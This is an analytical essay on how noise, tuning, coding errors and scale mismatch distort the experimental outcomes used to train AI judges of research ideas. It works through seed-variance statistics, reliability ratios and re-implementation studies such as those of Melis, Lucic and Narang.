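# Noise, cost and scale mismatch in experimental results used to train research judgment

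## How an experimental result becomes a training signal

Research judgment is the ability to predict which ideas or experiments will turn out well before running them. Human researchers acquire it slowly, by trying things and watching most of them fail. AI systems can now write the code for a machine learning experiment and run it, but a person or a model still has to choose which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured that choice separately from coding skill by having each model under test describe experiments in words while the same coding agent built and ran them all. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the scores of the best human experts with a little under half the computing time (a factor of 2.3, with a wide 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37). Current models therefore have some research judgment, but it is much less clear how to train them to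 have more.

### Imitating experts and learning from outcomes

A judge, meaning a model that scores or ranks research ideas, can learn by imitating people. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) paired papers from the same field and period and trained models to predict from titles and abstracts which paper in each pair had more citations. They had 720,341 pairs, and training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter model from 69.7% to 82.7%. Such labels are plentiful because researchers have already produced them. But they record how other researchers received a paper, which is only loosely related to whether its method works. A judge that learns to reproduce opinion also cannot detect where that opinion is wrong.

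The alternative is to learn from outcomes, the measured results of experiments. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took outcomes from published papers. Each example pairs two methods, and the label records which one did better on more benchmarks. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, ran new experiments instead. Somebody paid for the computation in both cases. According to *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026), outcomes also arrive too late to inform the decision about the idea being tested, so a judge can only apply what it learns from them to later ideas.

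Testing an idea takes far more resources than having an expert predict the result. In the study of published pairs, experts took 9.1 minutes on average to make a prediction. In Si and Yang's language-model task, testing one idea took eight GPUs for 25 minutes. They tested 128 ideas at a time, so each round of training used 1,024 GPUs and roughly 430 GPU-hours.

That experiment used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces a group of attempts, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely in future. When developers train chatbots this way, the reward often comes from a second model fitted to human preferences; for mathematics and coding, it can come from an answer key or software tests. An outcome reward is computed from an experimental result, which plays the role of the answer key but is itself a fairly indirect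 measurement.

### One idea from proposal to reward

Suppose someone writes a one- or two-sentence proposal to replace AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, with Muon, hoping to speed up the training of very large models. An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. AdamW adjusts each parameter separately, while Muon treats a layer's parameters as a matrix.

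The idea must first be turned into code. In the system of Si and colleagues, a language model drafts ten versions of the code change, revises any that do not fit the existing program, and passes on the first that does. That version may still fail to run or to implement the idea correctly. On one of the two tasks, 84% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ideas produced a valid result when Claude wrote the code, compared with 42% when GPT-5 wrote it.

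People have this problem too. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), a student team's account of setting a speed record for training a 124-million-parameter language model, mentions bugs in the first versions of five ideas, two of them optimizer changes. The record eventually came from a small correction to the model's attention layers. The team's first version of it followed the source paper closely and missed the required accuracy on every run. It worked after they let the model learn the correction's strength and applied it to six layers instead of three. A dataset that recorded only the first attempt would have listed a good idea as a failure.

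The next step is tuning, the choice of settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each parameter change. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that correcting the learning rate alone in a widely copied AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast. Many new optimizers have been reported to give a speedup of about that size, so an idea that does nothing can look impressive if the baseline, the existing method it is compared with, is badly tuned.

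Poor tuning of the new method has the opposite effect. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes AI agents that made about 10,000 optimizer runs, using about 14,000 H200 hours. The agents did not always retune the learning rate when they switched optimizers, and the company suspects that they dropped promising directions as a result. It cites the optimizers Shampoo and SOAP, which the agents abandoned in their first session. By the last session, both agents' best recipes used SOAP again, on part of the model.

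The training run is nearly always a proxy run, a small experiment that stands in for the target scale, which is the model size and amount of training at which people would use the idea. Wen and colleagues measured a speedup over a well-tuned AdamW of up to 1.4 times for the best optimizers at 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. A proxy can also differ from its target in batch size, the number of examples processed per step. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (Dang, 2026) shows that the winning optimizer can change with batch size, even after extensive tuning.

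The run ends in a score, here the validation loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it did not see in training. Small differences in loss matter a lot. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen et al., 2025) estimates that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in the computation required. The same code also gives a slightly different loss with a different seed, the number that starts the random number generator and so fixes the initial parameters and the order of the data. When the score is the percentage of test questions answered correctly, the choice of questions adds benchmark noise.

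A gain is measured against a baseline, and its size can depend a good deal on which baseline is used. The student team's modified model reached an average loss of 3.27865 over ten runs of 1,410 steps. The old recipe reached 3.27941 with its usual 1,440 steps and 3.28316 when cut to 1,410. The gain is therefore 0.0008 over the 1,440-step baseline and 0.0045 over the 1,410-step baseline.

The larger figure is about ten times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be luck. *modded nanoGPT WR* reports a p-value of 0.0014 for the smaller one, but that value matches a test of whether the new average is below the competition's threshold of 3.28. The published averages and spreads give a p-value of about 0.2 for the gap to the old recipe. The record still stands, because the aim was to pass the threshold sooner, but the weak result would matter to anyone who used the 0.0008 as evidence about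 the idea.

Last, a formula converts the score into a reward. Si and colleagues set the reward to one divided by the loss, or zero if the experiment failed to run. Their baseline loss of 3.255 gives a reward of 0.3072. The best of the first 50 ideas from Claude 4.5 Opus had a loss of 3.237, which gives 0.3089. That improvement adds only 0.0017 to the reward, while a coding failure lowers it by about 0.307, roughly 180 times as much. A model trained on this reward mostly learns to propose things that will run, and the model they trained did drift toward a few ideas that were easy to code.

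### The parts of a measured gain

Apart from the last conversion, the distortions along this path fit into one sum:

measured gain = true effect at the target scale + scale mismatch + effect of coding and tuning + chance

The true effect is the average gain the idea would show over endless repetitions at the target scale. Scale mismatch is the systematic difference between the idea's effect in the proxy run and at the target scale. The third term covers bugs, implementations that only partly follow the idea, and unequal tuning, whether they make the idea look better or worse. Chance covers random variation, including differences between seeds.

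Repeating an experiment reduces random error. If single runs scatter around their average with a standard deviation of e, the average of n independent runs scatters with a standard deviation of e/√n, so four times as many runs halve the error. Repetition need not reduce the other error terms at all. Ten runs of the same faulty code all contain the fault, and even a thousand runs at 124 million parameters don't remove the mismatch with larger models. Part of the benchmark noise also remains if every run uses the same test questions. Reducing these systematic errors takes different and usually more expensive work, such as a second implementation, a fresh search over settings, or a larger model.

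A single measured gain is not enough to determine how much each term contributed, and careful researchers can disagree about the split. Wen and colleagues found that the advantage of Muon and similar optimizers shrank as models grew. Qiu and colleagues measured a nearly constant speedup of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when they adjusted the learning rate and a related setting correctly for each size, but the advantage vanished quickly when the adjustment was incorrect. They attribute much of the apparent scale mismatch to a tuning effect that grows with scale. The two experiments differ in other ways, so the disagreement is not settled, but a judge would learn different lessons about the same optimizer depending on which results it was trained on.

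### How much of the variation is real

Whether noise matters depends on how far apart the ideas are. The reliability ratio expresses this as

s² / (s² + e²)

where s is the standard deviation of the true effects across ideas and e is the standard deviation of the noise in a measurement. It is the share of the variance in measured results that comes from real differences between ideas. A value of 1 means no noise, and a value near 0 means that the results are almost all noise.

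*Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (2026) gives figures for a worked example. It compares AdamW, a relative of Muon called NorMuon, and a "schedule-free" (SF) version of each, which does without a preset plan for lowering the learning rate. These are the validation losses at 125 million parameters:

| Optimizer | Seed 1337 | Seed 1338 | Seed 1339 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NorMuon | 3.292 | 3.305 | 3.304 |
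| SF-NorMuon | 3.318 | 3.320 | 3.316 |
| AdamW | 3.354 | 3.348 | 3.348 |
| SF-AdamW | 3.399 | 3.398 | 3.403 |

The four averages have a standard deviation of about 0.044, and runs of the same optimizer vary by about 0.004. The reliability ratio of a single run is then 0.044² / (0.044² + 0.004²), or about 0.99. One run of each would have been enough to rank the optimizers at this size.

Most research ideas differ less from each other than these optimizers do. In the speed-record project, single runs varied by about 0.0014. If we assume that the true effects of a batch of small refinements had a standard deviation of 0.001, which is of the same order as the gains the team was seeking, the reliability ratio of one run would be 0.34. Averaging eight runs of each idea would raise it to 0.80 but take eight times the compute.

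The ratio also determines how far to discount a result. *Regression dilution bias*, a paper on the same problem in medical statistics, shows that noise in a measured quantity flattens its apparent relationship with anything else by this factor. If the distributions are bell-shaped, as is usually assumed, and the average idea has no effect, a measured gain of 0.002 with a reliability of 0.34 gives an estimated true gain of about 0.0007.

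All of this assumes that the errors average zero, with no systematic bias. *Reflection on modern methods*, another paper on measurement error, states this assumption openly. The 0.99 above applies only to the 125-million-parameter models, not to the 772-million-parameter models in the same work, for which repeating every run was too expensive.

Suppose scale mismatch and coding effects vary from idea to idea, with a combined standard deviation of b, and are unrelated to the true effects. The ratio for n runs is then s² / (s² + b² + e²/n). If b equals s, the ratio cannot exceed one half, no matter how many seeds are run.

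A judge often needs only the order of the ideas, and agreement between two orderings is usually measured by rank correlation. It runs from -1, for a reversed order, to 1, for an identical one. The most common version, Spearman's, is 1 − 6D / (k(k² − 1)), where k is the number of items and D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. The four optimizers above finish in the same order on every seed, so any two seeds have a rank correlation of 1. If the top two changed places in a larger model, the correlation between the small and large runs would still be 0.8, even though the best optimizer in the small run would no longer be the best in the large one.

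### What the expert already knows

An experienced researcher has some estimate of an idea's value before seeing any result. This expert prior consists of a best guess and a degree of uncertainty, and its quality probably varies a great deal with the kind of idea. Wen and colleagues found that the majority vote of five specialists picked the better method in 48.9% of 45 pairs of published language-processing methods, no better than chance. The sample is small, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Because every method had made it into a paper, the test also left out the hopeless proposals that a specialist would quickly reject. The expert prior may be nearly worthless for choosing between respectable ideas of similar value and still prevent most of a laboratory's wasted runs.

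An outcome is useful only for the part of the true effect that the expert could not have guessed, so the reliability calculation has to account for the expert's prior. In the example of small refinements, suppose that expert estimates already account for half of the variance in true effects. The remaining variance, s², is then half as large, and the reliability of a single run, measured against what is still unknown, falls from 0.34 to 0.20. Improving on a more accurate expert therefore takes more runs.

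A judge also has to rank ideas nobody has tried, using outcomes that each describe only the idea tested. It must find patterns that hold across many outcomes, each affected differently by chance, coding, tuning and scale. The central question is how many outcomes a judge must be trained on, and how much they cost to produce, before it can rank new ideas better than an experienced researcher could without those outcomes.

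## Repeated-run studies of chance variation

Chance is the easiest part of a measured gain to study, because researchers can rerun an experiment with a new seed and see how much the result changes. Each repetition takes as much compute as the first run, so few people do this for every idea they try. Several groups have done it thoroughly for a handful of experiments, and their measurements show roughly how large a true difference must be for one run of each idea to usually reveal it.

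### Early evidence from simulated robots

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) ran the reinforcement learning algorithm TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, and the two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. A t-test gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. When nothing differs, a valid test gives a p-value that small about once in 600 tries, so either the split was unusual or the test, which they averaged over the whole of training, overstates the evidence. In either case, comparing averages of five runs can suggest a difference between algorithms where none exists. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds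 or fewer, and some averaged only their best runs.

The same experiments show that more seeds can't correct for differences between tasks. On HalfCheetah, the algorithm DDPG averaged a return of 5,037 (95% interval 3,664 to 6,574), ahead of ACKTR, PPO and TRPO in that order. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the four finished in the reverse order. The top three on Hopper were close enough that chance could have affected their order, but DDPG clearly went from best to worst. A judge trained on HalfCheetah results would have been wrong about Hopper even if those results had no noise.

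Some variation remains even when the seed is fixed. Parallel hardware can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, and a simulator may not replay events identically. *GzDRL* (2026) describes a version of the robot simulator Gazebo that fixes the replay problem. Five training runs with the same seed had learning curves that coincided, while the curves from five runs with different seeds spread widely. Deterministic software makes a result repeatable, which helps with finding bugs, but the result is still one draw from a wide distribution.

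### Where the variation comes from

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues measured each source of chance variation separately on five tasks, including image classification, sentence classification and predicting how protein fragments bind to immune molecules. For each source, they changed the seed 200 times and held everything else fixed. They measured numerical noise with another 200 runs in which every seed was fixed. To vary the data, they drew new training sets from the original dataset and tested on the examples left out.

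The choice of data produced the most variance. Initialization generally produced less than half as much, about the same as the order of the training examples. Tuning also added variance. Across 20 independent searches for good settings, with up to 200 trials each, it produced about as much on average as initialization. The sources interact, so their variances don't simply add up.

Researchers who repeat their runs often change only the initialization. This leaves the runs correlated, because they share the same data split and the same tuned settings. If V is the variance of one run and ρ is the average correlation between runs, the average of k runs has variance

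V/k + ρV(k − 1)/k

As k grows, this falls to ρV, not to zero. With ρ = 0.5, no number of runs is more informative than two independent ones. Bouthillier and colleagues found about the same limit in practice. Even on the task where this approach worked best, up to 100 runs that varied only the initialization were as informative as two fully independent repetitions. Varying everything except the tuning did much better, matching 2 to 100 independent repetitions depending on the task. Its 100 measurements took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours when each measurement had its own tuning search. An outcome averaged over ten seeds can therefore be much less certain than the spread of the ten runs suggests.

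Finite test sets add noise to benchmark scores. If a model answers a fraction p of m independent questions correctly, its score has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/m). In the three classification tasks, this formula came close to the variation that Bouthillier and colleagues observed when they resampled the data. The standard deviation is 1.4 percentage points for a score of 70% on 1,000 questions, and 9.1 points for a score of 50% on 30 questions. One year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a common test of reasoning models, has about 30 questions.

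Language models also usually sample their answers, so the same model can get a question right once and wrong the next time. How much this affects the score depends on the model's chance of solving each question. Suppose a model scores 50% on average on the 30 questions. If it has an even chance on every question, all of the 9.1 points come from sampling, and averaging 16 answers per question reduces them to 2.3. If it always solves 15 questions and never solves the other 15, sampling contributes nothing, and the 9.1 points describe how much its score would vary across other sets of similar questions. Only a longer test can reduce that variation.

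### How often one run picks the wrong idea

Suppose idea A is truly better than idea B by δ, and single runs of each scatter around their averages with standard deviation σ. The difference between one run of A and one run of B has average δ and variance σ² + σ² = 2σ². If the noise is bell-shaped, the chance that B comes out ahead is

Φ(−δ/(σ√2))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With n runs of each idea, σ becomes σ/√n.

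A conventional significance test asks for more than the right order. It should declare a difference only 5% of the time when there is none, and detect a real difference of δ 80% of the time (its power). The difference between two averages of n runs has a standard error of σ√(2/n). The 5% level requires an observed gap of 1.96 standard errors, and 80% power requires the true gap to be another 0.84 above that. Setting δ = 2.80σ√(2/n) and solving gives

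n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

runs of each idea. If the goal is only to pick the better idea 95% of the time, the first formula gives n ≈ 5.4σ²/δ², about a third as many.

| True difference | Wrong pick from one run each | Runs per idea for a 95% correct pick | Runs per idea for a conventional test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 8% | 2 | 4 |
| σ | 24% | 6 | 16 |
| σ/2 | 36% | 22 | 64 |
| σ/4 | 43% | 87 | 256 |

Halving the difference between two ideas quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. The wrong-pick rate rises more slowly, and even when the difference is a quarter of σ, one run of each idea picks the better one slightly more often than a coin toss would. Such a comparison is nearly useless for deciding about that one idea, but a judge learns from many comparisons together, so discarding every outcome that fails a significance test would be a mistake.

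Bouthillier and colleagues estimated that the average improvement reported on the older benchmarks was about 2σ, which is fairly large by this standard. They simulated a researcher who runs each method once and accepts the new one only if it wins by at least that much. The researcher accepted about 10% of methods that were no better and missed about 75% of worthwhile improvements. The wrong-pick calculation gives similar figures. With no true difference, the new method wins by at least 2σ 8% of the time, and with a true advantage of σ, it fails to do so 76% of the time. Averaging 50 runs with the same threshold raised the miss rate to about 90%, because the averages were precise enough to show that most real gains were below 2σ.

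### Small gains in language-model training

*AUTOSCIENTISTS* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) gives enough detail to apply both formulas to a current research task. It describes a team of AI agents that propose and run experiments. In one task, the agents modify a program that trains a small language model for five minutes on one H100 GPU. The score is bits per byte, the average number of bits the model uses to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. Rerunning five configurations with new seeds gave a standard deviation of about 0.0007.

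One search of 75 experiments produced seven accepted improvements. The table treats each measured gain as if it were the true one.

| Change | Measured gain | Wrong pick from one run each | Runs per version for a conventional test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the batch size | 0.0090 | under 0.1% | 1 |
| Widen the model | 0.0036 | under 0.1% | 1 |
| Remove one layer | 0.0019 | 3% | 3 |
| Fewer optimizer iterations | 0.0011 | 14% | 7 |
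| Remove a numerical safety margin | 0.0006 | 29% | 25 |
| Shorten the attention window | 0.0005 | 30% | 29 |
| Shorten it again | 0.0004 | 34% | 45 |

A single run was more than enough to detect the two largest gains, which account for about three quarters of the total improvement. Conventional tests of the three smallest would take 198 runs if each comparison used fresh runs of both versions. The whole search used less than two fifths as many. The true number needed is probably higher than 198, because accepted results tend to be overestimates.

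The nanoGPT speed-record project is in a similar position, since its single-run noise is 0.0014 and detecting its gain of 0.0008 over the old recipe would take about 49 runs of each version. Showing that a recipe passes the competition's threshold takes fewer runs. A fixed threshold has no noise, so a conventional test needs only about 8σ²/δ² runs, where σ is the single-run noise and δ is the distance to the threshold. The team's margin of 0.00135 requires about nine runs, and the team made ten.

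### What research agents do about noise

The agents in AutoScientists share a "champion", the best program so far, and test each change against its score. They accept a gain above 2σ immediately. For a smaller gain, they run the new program on a second seed and accept the change only if both runs beat the champion. The system estimates σ from these pairs of runs once it has three of them, so the estimate requires no extra experiments.

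This rule is stricter when the champion's recorded score was lucky. If the score equals the champion's true average, a change with no effect passes 26% of the time (2% by exceeding 2σ and 24% by winning twice), and a real improvement of σ passes 73% of the time. If the score was lucky by σ, those rates fall to 3% and 26%. Champions tend to have lucky scores because they were selected for winning. This protects the search from false gains but also makes it reject many good small ideas. The log of accepted and rejected changes would therefore be a biased training set for a judge unless someone reran the champion from time to time. In a second search, one of the seven accepted "improvements" was a recalibration of the starting champion.

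Gao and colleagues also compare different ways of organizing the agents, which should be judged against the variation between whole searches rather than the noise between training runs. When they fixed the teams at the start, the search ended at 0.9794, against 0.9777 for the full system, a gap they note is more than twice the noise between training runs. But three independent searches with the full system ended at 0.9777, 0.9795 and 0.9780, so one did slightly worse than the search with fixed teams. One search of each kind is not enough to show that reorganizing the teams helped. The evidence is much better for the full system's advantage over a single agent on a protein task, where three searches with each reached average correlations of 0.838 and 0.809, with standard deviations of 0.004 and 0.006.

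Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, use more repeated runs. Their agent tunes the training of neural networks that steer a spacecraft. The system first runs a baseline on ten seeds to measure the noise, and after the search it reruns the leading candidates on fresh seeds. It accepts a candidate if its average beats the baseline's by at least two standard deviations and every run meets the safety requirements.

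The reruns changed the winner on both problems. In a docking task, where lower scores are better, the best single run scored 0.33 with a network 128 units wide. Over ten fresh seeds, that network averaged 0.61 with a standard deviation of 0.24, while a network 256 units wide averaged 0.38 with a standard deviation of 0.07. The baseline's standard deviation was 1.55. Noise thus differed by a factor of about 20 between configurations of the same program, so a baseline's noise may be a poor guide to the noise of the ideas that beat it. When two ideas have different noise, σ_A² + σ_B² replaces 2σ² in the wrong-pick formula.

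The noise estimate is also uncertain. For bell-shaped noise, a standard deviation estimated from K runs has a relative error of roughly 1/√(2(K − 1)), which is 24% for ten runs and 50% for three. When Jain and Linares tested which of the agent's edits mattered, the learning rate seemed important based on a noise estimate from a small sample. It no longer seemed important after they measured the noise over ten seeds.

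Repeating an entire research project is more expensive still. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, gave coding agents eight H200 GPUs for 12 hours to improve published scientific models, in a testbed called AGENT4SCI. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 four times on each of six benchmarks, at up to 96 GPU-hours per run. These are the percentage improvements over the published method:

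| Benchmark | Four runs | Mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| ATAT (astronomy) | 0.8, 0.5, 0.9, −0.3 | 0.5 ± 0.5 |
| DART-Eval (genomics) | 6.1, 5.8, 6.4, 6.2 | 6.1 ± 0.3 |
| TIDMAD (dark matter) | 7.4, 7.7, 7.1, 7.8 | 7.5 ± 0.3 |
| CheMixHub (chemistry) | 11.9, 12.4, 10.7, 11.3 | 11.6 ± 0.7 |
| Mars-Bench (planetary images) | 46.4, 45.1, 47.6, 44.3 | 45.9 ± 1.5 |
| PFDelta (power grids) | 64.4, 65.3, 32.5, 29.4 | 47.9 ± 19.6 |

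Four of the six gains repeat closely, which is encouraging for anyone who can do only one run. The PFDelta results vary widely across four runs, and Zhong and colleagues explain that the agent found a useful reformulation of the training objective in only two of them. Those two runs had similar results, as did the other two. Most of the variation therefore came from which idea the agent tried, and much less from how well a given idea worked. A dataset that records the outcome of each specific idea would avoid most of this noise, while one that records only the agent and its final score would include all of it.

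The PFDelta result also affects comparisons between agents. Opus averaged 10.4% over the 20 benchmarks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 9.6%. If Opus's recorded PFDelta run had been the 29.4% one, its average would have been about 8.7%, below Sonnet's. Zhong and colleagues say their averages should not be used as a leaderboard.

### Pairing, shared seeds and smoother scores

The formulas so far assume that the noise in the two ideas' results is unrelated. Researchers can often make the results share some noise, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If the correlation between the two results is r, the variance of the difference falls from 2σ² to 2σ²(1 − r). The number of runs needed falls by the same factor, so a correlation of 0.75 reduces it to a quarter.

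The simplest way to do this is to test both ideas on the same questions. If two models each score about 70% on separate sets of 1,000 questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 2.0 percentage points. If they answer the same 1,000 questions, and exactly one model is right on 10% of them, the standard error is 1.0 point. This takes no extra work, and most benchmarks already do it, although the result then applies most directly to those questions.

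Sharing training seeds is less dependable. A seed gives two programs the same initial parameters only if they use the random numbers in the same way, which a change to the model's architecture can easily prevent. Even when the initial parameters match, small differences can grow during training. In the comparison of NorMuon and AdamW in *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization*, the seed that gave NorMuon its lowest loss gave AdamW its highest. The standard deviation of the gap between the two optimizers was 0.011 across the three seeds, whereas unrelated runs with the same individual spreads would have given 0.008. Three seeds are far too few to estimate a correlation, but these results show no sign that pairing helped.

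Sharing runs widely across a dataset can also do harm. If 100 ideas are all compared with one run of the baseline and that run was lucky, all 100 measured gains are too low by the same amount. The ranking of the ideas doesn't change, but a judge trained to predict which ideas beat the baseline would learn to underestimate how often they do. Repeating the baseline is a fix that adds little compute per idea, because all the ideas share the extra runs.

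A third option is a less noisy score. *Signal and Noise* (2025) covers 30 benchmarks and 375 language models with 60 million to 32 billion parameters. Small experiments led to more reliable decisions on benchmarks with a higher signal-to-noise ratio, where the differences between models are larger relative to random variation. If this ratio is s/e, in the notation of the reliability ratio, a value of 2 corresponds to a reliability of 0.8 and a value of 1 to 0.5. Dropping noisy subtasks and averaging the results of several checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) both helped, and both take much less compute than training again.

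However, checkpoints from one run share their initialization and data order, so averaging them cannot remove all of the seed noise. A longer or smoother test cannot remove it all either. The bits-per-byte score in AutoScientists is already continuous and computed on about 21 million tokens (word fragments), yet it still varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.0007. A better score could remove most of the noise from accuracy on a few dozen questions, but more training runs are still the main way to detect gains of 0.0005 in a pretraining run.

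## Re-implementation and retuning studies

To measure how much a result depends on coding and tuning, someone has to re-implement or retune the method, preferably someone who did not invent it. Repeating a run with new seeds leaves the code and tuning unchanged. Between 2017 and 2021, several groups re-implemented or retuned methods with good published results, and most of the gains shrank or disappeared.

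### Retuning the baseline

*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared three designs for recurrent networks, the kind of language model that preceded the Transformer. The LSTM dates from 1997. The recurrent highway network (RHN) and NAS, a design found by automated search, were newer and had better published scores. Melis and colleagues gave all three the same number of parameters and used an automatic tuner to set the learning rate and several other settings, which took about 1,500 trials for one of the LSTMs. The test results below are for Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text, and are measured in perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better.

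| Design | Best earlier result at similar size | Retuned, 24 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

Retuning improved the LSTM by 10.7 points and the two newer designs by 3.2 and 4.3 points, which moved the LSTM from last place to first. Seed noise was about 0.4 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The LSTM also won on a second dataset, and the designs nearly tied on a third. Another group working at the same time reached 57.3 with an LSTM of the same size.

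Melis and colleagues suspect that the RHN's inventors had tuned it more thoroughly than anyone had tuned the LSTM, and they call this imbalance nearly unavoidable when developing a new model. Because the error consistently favors the new method, collecting more papers does not average it out. A judge trained on published comparisons, such as the method pairs of Wen, Si and colleagues, could learn that newer methods are better when they have only been tuned more.

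Settings that work well on one dataset may also work poorly on another. An LSTM with the Penn Treebank settings scored 76.3 on the second dataset, and tuning it on that dataset lowered the score to 65.9. This 10.4-point difference is larger than the 9.7 points between the best LSTM and the RHN.

Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, did a similar study of GANs, image generators that learn by trying to fool a second network. They tried 100 random choices of settings for each of seven variants on four datasets, then retrained the best choice 50 times with new seeds. Reproducing the work would take about 6.85 GPU-years. With enough tuning, most variants reached similar scores, and a worse variant could beat a better one that had been tuned much less.

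Lucic and colleagues found no evidence that any variant consistently beat the original "non-saturating" GAN. Their averages are slightly more favorable to newer work than this suggests, since the WGAN variant scored better than the original on all four datasets. Its lead was negligible on handwritten digits and large on faces (41.3 against 55.0, where lower is better). The 50 reruns make these averages precise, but each variant had only one wide search per dataset, so the reruns do not show how much a second search would have changed the result.

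Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together. Papers often claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of methods a decade old. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found that many comparisons had changed other things besides the method. One widely cited paper used a ResNet50 network, while the methods it was compared with used GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet50 already scored 48.7% on a set of bird photographs, and GoogleNet scored 41.1%. Most papers also used test scores to choose their settings or to decide which version of the model to report.

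Musgrave and colleagues gave every method the same network, batch size and image processing, and tuned each one without looking at the test data. Most methods then performed about equally well. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that published scores had trended clearly upward, yet a well-tuned contrastive loss, the field's starting point, performed nearly as well as the newer methods. These groups probably chose fields where they already doubted the progress, so their results do not give a failure rate for machine learning as a whole.

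### One recipe for every idea

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, tested many published changes to the Transformer in one codebase and found that most did not help. They suggest that the changes often depend on details of the original implementation or task. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, summarize the earlier study as finding about five meaningful improvements out of more than 40 changes, in models of about 220 million parameters. Narang and colleagues also tested whether poor tuning explained the results. They tried 25 configurations of one disappointing modification, and 23 still underperformed, which is some evidence against that explanation, but only for that modification.

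Zhao and colleagues repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes at 1.2 billion parameters, scoring each model by its average accuracy on 12 benchmarks. Two changes, HybridNorm and Softpick, beat the baseline after a correction for testing many ideas at once, and five were clearly worse. The evidence for HybridNorm is weaker than it appears because its gain of 0.7 percentage points comes from a single run, and the test treats the baseline's standard deviation of 0.2 points as exact, although it was estimated from three runs. Allowing for the uncertainty in that estimate gives a p-value of about 0.11, even without the correction. Softpick averaged 0.9 points above the baseline, with three runs of each.

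Using one recipe for every method saves compute and stops researchers from tuning their favorites. Zhao and colleagues argue that tuning each method separately would bring back the favoritism they wanted to remove. They also concede that a shared recipe puts ideas that need a different one at a disadvantage. This disadvantage can be large. In the optimizer experiments of Qiu and colleagues, a real speedup vanished when the settings were wrong for the model's size.

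A shared codebase can also restrict the implementation. Zhao and colleagues tested only a partial version of HyperConnections, a method that passes several streams of information between layers, because the codebase they used could not accommodate the rest. The partial version lost 2.0 points. A dataset that recorded this result under the method's name would mislead a judge about the full version.

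Comparing methods after equal tuning estimates how well an idea works with a given amount of effort, while comparing them under a fixed recipe measures how well it works as a drop-in change. An idea can do well in one comparison and badly in the other, so a dataset that includes both kinds needs to record which one produced each outcome.

### Ideas on paper and after execution

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, studied untested ideas, whereas published methods have at least worked for their inventors. The ideas came from an earlier study in which expert reviewers scored written proposals for new ways to prompt language models. Each of 43 researchers named their preferred topics and received a random idea from those topics. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24.

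The researchers had three months and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details such as datasets and baselines but not the proposed method, and each submitted code and a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, who did not know which ideas came from the agent, wrote 181 reviews. These are the average scores out of 10:

| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
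|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

From proposal to finished paper, scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on all four measures. Harsher reviewing of finished papers would not by itself explain this difference, because it would have lowered the human scores as well. The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas as proposals but lower as finished papers, although with 43 projects the final difference is not statistically significant. Treating every review as independent makes it significant on most measures, but this overstates the evidence because each project had four or five reviews.

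Worse execution does not seem to explain the drop. Reviewers gave both groups nearly the same scores for code quality and for faithfulness to the original idea. In six AI projects, the researchers replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one to save time and money, and leaving those projects out did not change the conclusions. The reviewers' comments suggest that the drop occurred because those who read proposals often assumed that the method would work, while those who read finished papers could see weak results, missing baselines and high computing costs.

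Scores given before execution were also a poor guide to how individual ideas ranked afterward. The Spearman correlation between effectiveness scores before and after execution was 0.11 for the AI ideas and −0.09 for the human ideas. With so few ideas, the standard error is a little over 0.2, so a moderate positive correlation is still possible, and noise in the reviews would lower the measured correlation even if the true one were strong. Random assignment makes the group averages comparable, but because each idea had only one executor, a low score after execution could reflect a bad idea or a good idea assigned to the wrong person.

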